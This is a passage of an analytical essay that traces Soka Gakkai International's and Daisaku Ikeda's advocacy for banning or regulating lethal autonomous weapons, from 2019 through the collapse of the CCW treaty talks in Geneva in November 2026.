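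Ikeda mentions the institute when he discusses climate change. He draws on its research on Pacific Island communities for the idea that people who lose their land lose a sense of identity and continuity, even if they find material security elsewhere. In the passage on AI he cites SIPRI, the UN and the Berlin declaration. Kawai had been at the institute for three months by then and could have suggested the SIPRI book. The passages the two men cite, on alarmism and on arms races, are only two pages apart. But SIPRI is an obvious source on the subject, and Ikeda had also cited it in 2019, so the overlap is weak evidence that Kawai helped him.

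### The 2021 and 2022 proposals

The next proposal, Ikeda's (2021) *Value Creation in a Time of Crisis*, is a better test of the brief's influence because it came out three months after the brief. It was mainly about the COVID-19 pandemic. Ikeda mentioned LAWS once, noting that a UN report on a worldwide public consultation listed a ban on them among ten priorities for the future. He used the list to show public support for international cooperation on disarmament, and his main concern there was the nuclear ban treaty, which had entered into force four days earlier. He did not cite Kawai or any other publication by the institute.

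The pandemic had delayed the NPT conference, so states had not yet had the chance to take up Ikeda's request on AI. He now asked the conference for a discussion of what security means in an age of pandemics and climate change, and for pledges not to use nuclear weapons and to freeze their development. He did not ask again for talks on AI.

Ikeda (2022) repeated the request a year later in *Transforming Human History*, the last proposal of the series. Japan was to host the 2023 summit of the G7, a group of leading industrial democracies, and he suggested holding a high-level meeting on nuclear weapons in Hiroshima at the same time. He wanted the meeting to discuss prohibiting both cyberattacks on nuclear weapons systems and the integration of AI into their operation. He referred readers to his 2020 proposal and offered no new argument. The shorter version for SGI's website includes the Hiroshima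 meeting but omits AI and cyberattacks.

The 2022 proposal does not mention LAWS. As in 2020, Ikeda credits the institute with research on climate change in the Pacific, and he praises it for holding conferences in the places that a problem affects most. The lack of any reference to Kawai's brief is more significant because Ikeda was willing to publicise the institute's work when it suited his theme. The sources he named on weapons and AI came from outside the institute.

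### The interfaith statements

SGI kept campaigning against autonomous weapons while Ikeda was writing about other subjects. On 4 February 2021 it issued a statement with the World Council of Churches (a fellowship of mainly Protestant and Orthodox churches) and Pax Christi Northern California (part of a Catholic peace movement). According to SGI's *SGI Joins Call for Ban on Killer Robots* (2021), the three groups wanted to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force and called for a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons.

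This demand was firmer than the one in the October 2018 interfaith statement, and it covered more than war. The text quoted in Soka Gakkai International's *Joint Interfaith Statement on Killer Robots* (2021) expresses concern about technology that mediates lethal force "in armed conflict and policing". IHL applies only to armed conflict, so a ban based on that law alone would not cover police use of such weapons against a country's own citizens. Kawai had argued for bringing in human rights law, which is one way to fill this gap, but the statement bases its case on human dignity and the worth of life.

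The next joint statement came out of a coalition meeting in Costa Rica in February 2023. The subject was "digital dehumanisation", which the World Council of Churches' *WCC joins other organizations in interfaith statement* (2023) describes as reducing people to data points and then making decisions that may harm them. On this view, autonomous weapons are objectionable because their sensors match people to profiles and never treat anyone as an individual. This objection would hold even if a weapon never mistook a civilian for a soldier, so it is more robust than one based on errors. People who care only about the number of deaths may not find it persuasive.

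Hayato Yamashita, SGI's programme coordinator for peace and global issues, attended the meeting. He then spoke at a conference on autonomous weapons that Costa Rica's government held for Latin American and Caribbean states. Soka Gakkai International's *SGI Representative Speaks at Conference on Autonomous Weapons* (2023) reports that he called for a treaty "regulating autonomy in weapon systems".

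That May, the coalition's interfaith group presented its statement to the GGE in Geneva. The *Statement of the Inter-faith Group of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (World Council of Churches, 2023) calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or that cannot be used with meaningful human control, and for regulation that keeps people in control of weapons with limited autonomy. Soka Gakkai International lists the statement among its joint interfaith work.

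The demands SGI now supported were more precise than Ikeda's comprehensive ban and close to what the Red Cross had recommended since 2021. They also resemble Kawai's distinction between weapons that are illegal by nature and weapons that are legal within limits. That distinction is standard in IHL, so the resemblance does not show that SGI took anything from his brief.

Fifteen Christian, Buddhist and Muslim organisations supported the appeal, according to Pax Christi International's *“Protect Us All” from this Threat to Humanity* (2023). They stated a "faith-based conviction" that machines will never have human consciousness or awareness. Ikeda's warning that robotic weapons kill without any pang of conscience depends on a similar belief. Governments can support human control without sharing this belief, because a court cannot usefully punish a machine whether or not it is conscious.

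The appeal did not break the deadlock in Geneva. By then 90 states wanted binding rules, but Pax Christi International reported that Russia had again led efforts to block progress. The GGE did agree on what the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2023) calls "a structure of non-binding prohibitions and limitations". The ICRC thought this could become the basis for new law but needed more specific rules. Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) later cited the statement as evidence of religious opinion, alongside the views of two popes.

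### Films and exhibitions

SGI also tried to reach people who do not follow UN talks. It says it helped promote and screen *Immoral Code*, a documentary about the ethics of autonomous weapons. Its campaigning has also included *Automated by Design*, an exhibition on the subject.

SGI had long used the same methods against nuclear weapons. Ikeda wrote in 2020 that an exhibition it had developed with the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons had been to some ninety cities since 2012. The opening panels asked visitors what they treasured most, because he thought images of mass destruction made people look away. In a report to the UN, SGI also lists its support for a film about the Soviet nuclear test site at Semipalatinsk.

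This kind of work suits a movement with millions of members and local organisations in many countries. It may matter in the long term, because governments can more easily ignore an issue that few voters have heard of. But the number of cities or screenings measures only how widely SGI spread its message. A film can also win support for human control without settling the legal questions that Kawai raised.

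### Ikeda's last months

Ikeda published no peace proposal in January 2023, but he continued to comment on nuclear weapons. In a statement on 27 April, carried by the Indonesian news agency ANTARA (2023), he urged the G7 leaders to take bold steps to resolve the war in Ukraine and to lead discussions on pledges never to use nuclear weapons first. Their summit in Hiroshima began on 19 May, the day the GGE finished its session in Geneva. Ikeda died on 15 November 2023, aged 95.

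## From 2024 to 2026: SGI's appeals after Ikeda's death

### Two submissions to the UN

In December 2023, a few weeks after Ikeda died, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons, with 152 states in favour. A second resolution a year later led to consultations in New York in May 2025, according to Global Issues' *Killer Robots* (2025). Supporters of a treaty now had a second forum, and because the Assembly decides by vote, no single state could block them there. Campaigners also had more chances to be heard. The Secretary-General's August 2024 report on the weapons summarised the views of 73 states and 33 civil society organisations (Klare and Liang, *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls*, 2024).

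While UN members were drafting the Pact for the Future, a broad declaration they adopted in September 2024, SGI briefly addressed autonomous weapons in its *Inputs for the Pact for the Future*. It asked states to finish negotiating a legally binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" on these weapons by 2026. This was one of five requests on peace and security, which also included early warning systems for extreme weather and a deadline for eliminating nuclear weapons. SGI named no risks and did not say which autonomous weapons states should prohibit. It credited the call for a treaty by 2026 to Guterres, so the request shows that SGI supported him but little about its own thinking.

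SGI wrote at more length in 2025, when the Secretary-General was collecting views on military uses of AI in general. SGI's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General* begins with the opacity of AI systems. If a system identifies the wrong target, investigators may be unable to tell whether the training data, the algorithm or the circumstances of the attack were at fault, which makes it hard to hold anyone responsible. SGI also warned that biased systems could be deadly for certain groups, and that an arms race could spread autonomous weapons to armed groups and criminals.

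Its most developed argument was about speed. Armed forces want to decide faster than their opponents, but haste can escalate a crisis that negotiators might have calmed, and leaves people little time to supervise the machines. Ikeda had made the same argument about nuclear weapons in 2020, and SGI now applied it to military AI as a whole.

In its submission, SGI warned of serious consequences "without regulation" and appealed for courageous leadership, but it proposed no specific measure, not even the treaty it had requested for the Pact. The Secretary-General published his report, his first on the subject, later that year, and the General Assembly agreed to hold informal exchanges in 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* by Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin. Because SGI's submission contained no proposals, it gave diplomats little to use in those discussions.

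### The statement of July 2026

SGI made its fullest case on 23 July 2026, in a statement by its Global Perspectives Committee. The committee, made up of SGI leaders from several regions, develops ideas from Ikeda's peace proposals. This was its third statement, according to Soka Gakkai International's *SGI Issues Statement Calling for Early Regulation of Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The GGE was due to hold its final session five weeks later, and the CCW's member states would decide what to do next at a Review Conference in November.

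Soka Gakkai International objects that autonomous weapons reduce the people they attack to "data", and fears that this will trivialise killing. It presents this as a Buddhist concern for the dignity of life, but others had reached the same view from different starting points. Stop Killer Robots had been campaigning against "digital dehumanisation" for several years, and SGI quotes a May 2026 encyclical in which Pope Leo XIV wrote that AI in war reduces "victims to data".

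SGI is more specific about profiling. It warns that algorithms may absorb and amplify social prejudices about ethnicity and race, so that a weapon attacks people on a presumption of "inherent criminality". By this it means the assumption that members of a group will behave in a certain way. A profile of a typical fighter might, for example, fit most young men in a district. A weapon could attack people on this basis even when it is working as its designers intended.

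SGI is less careful in describing errors. It says the weapons may suffer from "hallucinations", a word that usually refers to false statements by language models. Mistaking a farmer's tool for a rifle is a different kind of error, and a weapon need not contain a language model. SGI had explained the problem of opacity better in its 2025 submission.

It then goes further, claiming that if autonomous weapons became the main means of warfare, people would lose the power to end wars. It connects this with the loss of conscience as a restraint but does not explain how people would lose this power. Governments would still decide whether to go on fighting, and a commander might find it easier to recall machines than angry troops. SGI could have used its earlier argument about speed, since two automated forces that react to each other in seconds might spread a conflict before anyone could halt it.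 Leaders might also feel less pressure to make peace if few of their own soldiers were dying. These are reasons to expect longer or wider wars, but people would still be able to decide to end them.

The following parable comes from the Dirghagama, a collection of early Buddhist sutras. A king abandons the old laws that put his people's welfare first, and society slowly decays until people attack anyone they meet, as a hunter kills deer. In this "kalpa of weapons", or age of armaments, the human lifespan shrinks drastically. A few people refuse to join in and tell others, "If you do not harm me, I will not harm you." When the survivors meet, they rejoice to find each other alive and treat strangers as family. Compassion and peace gradually return.

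SGI argues that a vow like this would mean nothing in a war fought by machines. The story resembles Weizsäcker's account of the two columns that passed each other at night, because in both cases strangers survive by trusting each other not to attack. A weapon cannot make or accept an offer not to attack unless someone has programmed it to. Governments could still agree on a ceasefire and order their machines to keep it, but restraint between individuals on the battlefield would disappear.

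The committee supports this with Ikeda's 2014 warning about weapons that feel no remorse and his 2019 passage on the "ethical disconnect". SGI left the ethical disconnect out of its summaries of his proposal in 2019 but quoted the passage at length in 2026. By then autonomous weapons were no longer hypothetical, and many other organisations were making the legal and military arguments.

### Would precise weapons spare civilians?

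States that resist regulation often argue that more precise weapons will kill fewer civilians. The United States made this argument in a 2018 paper for the GGE. Ikeda replied in 2019 by comparing "good" autonomous weapons with "clean" nuclear ones, which did not answer whether more precise weapons would in fact kill fewer civilians.

In 2026, SGI tried a different reply, asking whether a state would still find such weapons acceptable if other states built them and used them against its own people. It added a passage from Ikeda's 2015 proposal, which it acknowledged was about human rights and not disarmament. Ikeda wrote that nobody accepts violence born of prejudice when it targets their own family, but that people often excuse it when the victims belong to another group.

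The question is a fair test of whether a government is consistent, and a useful reminder that no country will keep this technology to itself for long. But it does not answer the argument that the weapons would be more precise. A government could reply that if an enemy is going to attack anyway, it would rather the enemy used weapons that hit barracks rather than houses. If the weapons were more precise, their spread might benefit civilians on all sides. SGI needed to show either that the weapons would not be more precise or that precision would not protect people.

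The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom took the first approach in its own 2025 submission to the Secretary-General, arguing that AI lacks the accuracy and the ability to interpret and comply with international law. This is a direct answer to the claim, but it could become less persuasive as the technology improves.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who addressed the Geneva talks as an expert in 2015, distrusts this argument. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, he calls the campaigners' early focus on accidental targeting "a strategic mistake". Russell has long been more concerned about scale. Because the weapons need no operators, a small group could launch them in huge numbers and kill everyone who fits a description, and greater precision would make such an attack more effective.

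SGI's own warning about profiling comes close to this and would have been a better reply. A weapon can hit the person it selected and still kill the wrong person because the profile was wrong. SGI's demand for a ban on anti-personnel weapons also helps its case more than it seems to have noticed, because the argument from precision is weakest for these weapons, which SGI most wants to prohibit. A sensor can often recognise a missile or a tank by its shape and speed, but whether a person is a lawful target may depend on what they are doing. Soldiers may not attack an enemy who is surrendering or badly wounded, for example.

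### From a total ban to a ban on anti-personnel weapons

In 2019 Ikeda asked for a treaty "comprehensively prohibiting" the development and use of LAWS. In 2026 SGI asked for international regulation of autonomous weapons and, "above all", a comprehensive ban on those designed to select and engage human targets, a smaller class of weapons than Ikeda had wanted to ban.

SGI changed its position while Ikeda was still alive, well before the 2026 statement. In February 2021 it wanted a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons, but by May 2023 it supported banning autonomous weapons that target people and regulating others. Ikeda's only published peace proposal between those dates, in January 2022, did not mention LAWS, so there is no public evidence of what he thought of the change.

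SGI's new position came from its partners. In November 2019, Stop Killer Robots had outlined a treaty that would prohibit some systems and set rules for others, and the Red Cross recommended a similar approach in May 2021. By SGI's account, the Red Cross proposed a provision banning anti-personnel AWS at the GGE session of March 2026, and Stop Killer Robots backed it. SGI then wrote that it "firmly aligns itself with this position".

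Nothing suggests that the institute's research played a part. Kawai did not choose between a ban and regulation in his 2020 brief, and the committee mentions neither him nor the institute. The committee also says that SGI has "consistently advocated" both prohibition and regulation, which is hard to reconcile with the total ban that Ikeda requested in 2019. In its press release, it says that Ikeda "first called for regulation" in 2014, but by his own account he urged a complete ban that year.

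The narrower demand would spare naval missile-defence guns, so more governments might accept it. But it fits less well with Ikeda's ethical argument. The ban would not cover a weapon that finds and destroys a tank by itself, because its target is an object, even though the attack would kill the crew. The person who launched it would be just as isolated from the fighting as the user of a weapon that targets individual soldiers.

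SGI still sets some limits on such weapons. It writes that decisions about attacks "must never be left solely to machines" and that people must stay meaningfully involved in developing and using any autonomous weapon. It also notes growing support in Geneva for "context-appropriate human judgment and control", a standard that would vary with the weapon and its surroundings. SGI does not say whether it would choose this standard or the stricter principle. Taken literally, the principle would rule out the anti-tank weapon, while the more flexible standard might allow it in an empty desert.

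### The institute's work on AI

On 11 August 2026, nineteen days after the statement, the institute posted a news item about it, *SGI Issues Statement on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026). The item repeats SGI's main demand, along with the quotation from the pope and Ikeda's 2014 warning. It identifies Clements as the institute's honorary director, whereas SGI had called him only a "peace scholar". It contains no analysis by the institute's researchers and does not mention the Red Cross proposal.

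The Toda Peace Institute had by then stopped treating new weapons technology as a separate subject. On its website, the institute labels *New Technologies, Security and Peace*, a programme close to Kawai's field, an "old theme". In March 2026 its five research programmes covered arms control, climate change, democracy, Northeast Asia, and social media and technology in peacebuilding, according to its Japanese website.

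The Toda Peace Institute published on AI in these years, but on problems other than autonomous weapons. In May 2025, *Democracy in the Digital Age* (Ryan 2025) argued that AI was entering public life without transparency or public consent. SGI raised a similar worry about military AI in its submission that year, but Ryan also proposed remedies, including independent oversight bodies with enforcement powers.

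On 30 and 31 October 2025, the Toda Peace Institute co-hosted a conference on nuclear arms control in Geneva. The summary by Foedit (2026), in *Nuclear Futures*, does not discuss autonomous weapons. One concern was that states close to having a nuclear weapon could use AI and advanced manufacturing to finish one faster and with less risk of detection. AI might also help inspectors by combining satellite images with other data. In a more cautious tone than SGI's, the summary adds that current debates "often exaggerate AI's immediate risks" while missing subtler ones.

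One suggestion from the conference was to verify what new technologies observably do instead of trying to police research and development. Nobody there seems to have applied this to autonomous weapons, but it bears on Ikeda's 2019 proposal to ban their development as well as their use. Inspectors would find a ban on development very hard to check, since a software update may be enough to make a remotely controlled weapon autonomous.

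The institute also had access to a specialist, the Northeastern University political scientist Denise Garcia. She has been a member of its research advisory council and vice-chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an academic group that helped to found the campaign. But the articles listed on the institute's author page for her, in *Curated expert opinion on intractable contemporary issues*, all date from 2021. For 2024 to September 2025, the institute's Japanese site lists one commentary about drones and nuclear weapons and none with autonomous weapons in its title. The list has gaps, so there may have been others. On present evidence, though, the institute published little or nothing on autonomous weapons in the years when SGI was making its most detailed appeals.

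### The Geneva talks fail to produce a mandate

When SGI published its statement, supporters of a treaty had reason to be hopeful. At the GGE's session in September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate a legally binding instrument, and by March 2026 the number had grown to 70. In November 2025, 156 states voted for a UN resolution on LAWS, while Russia, Israel and the United States voted against it, according to Vision of Humanity.

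SGI hoped that the GGE's final session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, would produce a report with a clear plan for negotiations and a ban on anti-personnel AWS. On 25 August, the UN and the Red Cross renewed their joint call for bans and restrictions (Associated Press, *UN warns world is ‘dangerously close’ to letting machines autonomously target*, Fortune, 2026). But the United States and Russia weakened the text piece by piece, and the GGE adopted what *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) calls a "heavily watered-down report".

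Ministers and UN officials then urged states to start treaty negotiations at the Review Conference, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). They spoke at a September forum in New York sponsored by six governments, the Red Cross and others.

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. The main proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led a push to finish within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*),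 only eight more than had wanted binding rules in 2023. The number of states that said they were ready to start negotiating had changed more since then.

Løvold describes how the text was weakened. By Thursday evening, delegates had proposed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and a qualified sentence suggested that the protocol would mainly clarify existing law. On Friday the protocol was renamed a "framework protocol", a term nobody could quite explain, and later described as an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still referred to negotiating "prohibitions and restrictions", the words SGI had used in its request for the Pact. Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to "negotiate", and both had been removed by half past three.

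The conference ended with a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but states left the instrument's legal status open. Ziegler (2026) notes in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that any of the CCW's 128 parties can now block a binding text.

The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that he had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Russia and the United States have both long maintained that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. The American government also has a strategic motive. In its 2025 National Security Strategy, it promised to dominate autonomous weapons, and a Pentagon memo in January 2026 set out a plan to speed up the department's use of AI, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. SGI's question about facing such weapons oneself does little to persuade a government that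 expects to stay ahead.

Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, said the delay put civilians at risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) called for taking the issue to another forum. SGI seems not to have issued a response by early December, and it is unclear whether the Toda Peace Institute has.

Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons could seek a majority vote in the General Assembly, as SGI and other campaigners did for the nuclear ban treaty. Russia and the United States would probably refuse to join, as they have with the nuclear ban, so the treaty would not bind two of the countries whose weapons most concern campaigners. It could still set a standard for other countries, and it could include the ban on anti-personnel weapons that SGI wants.
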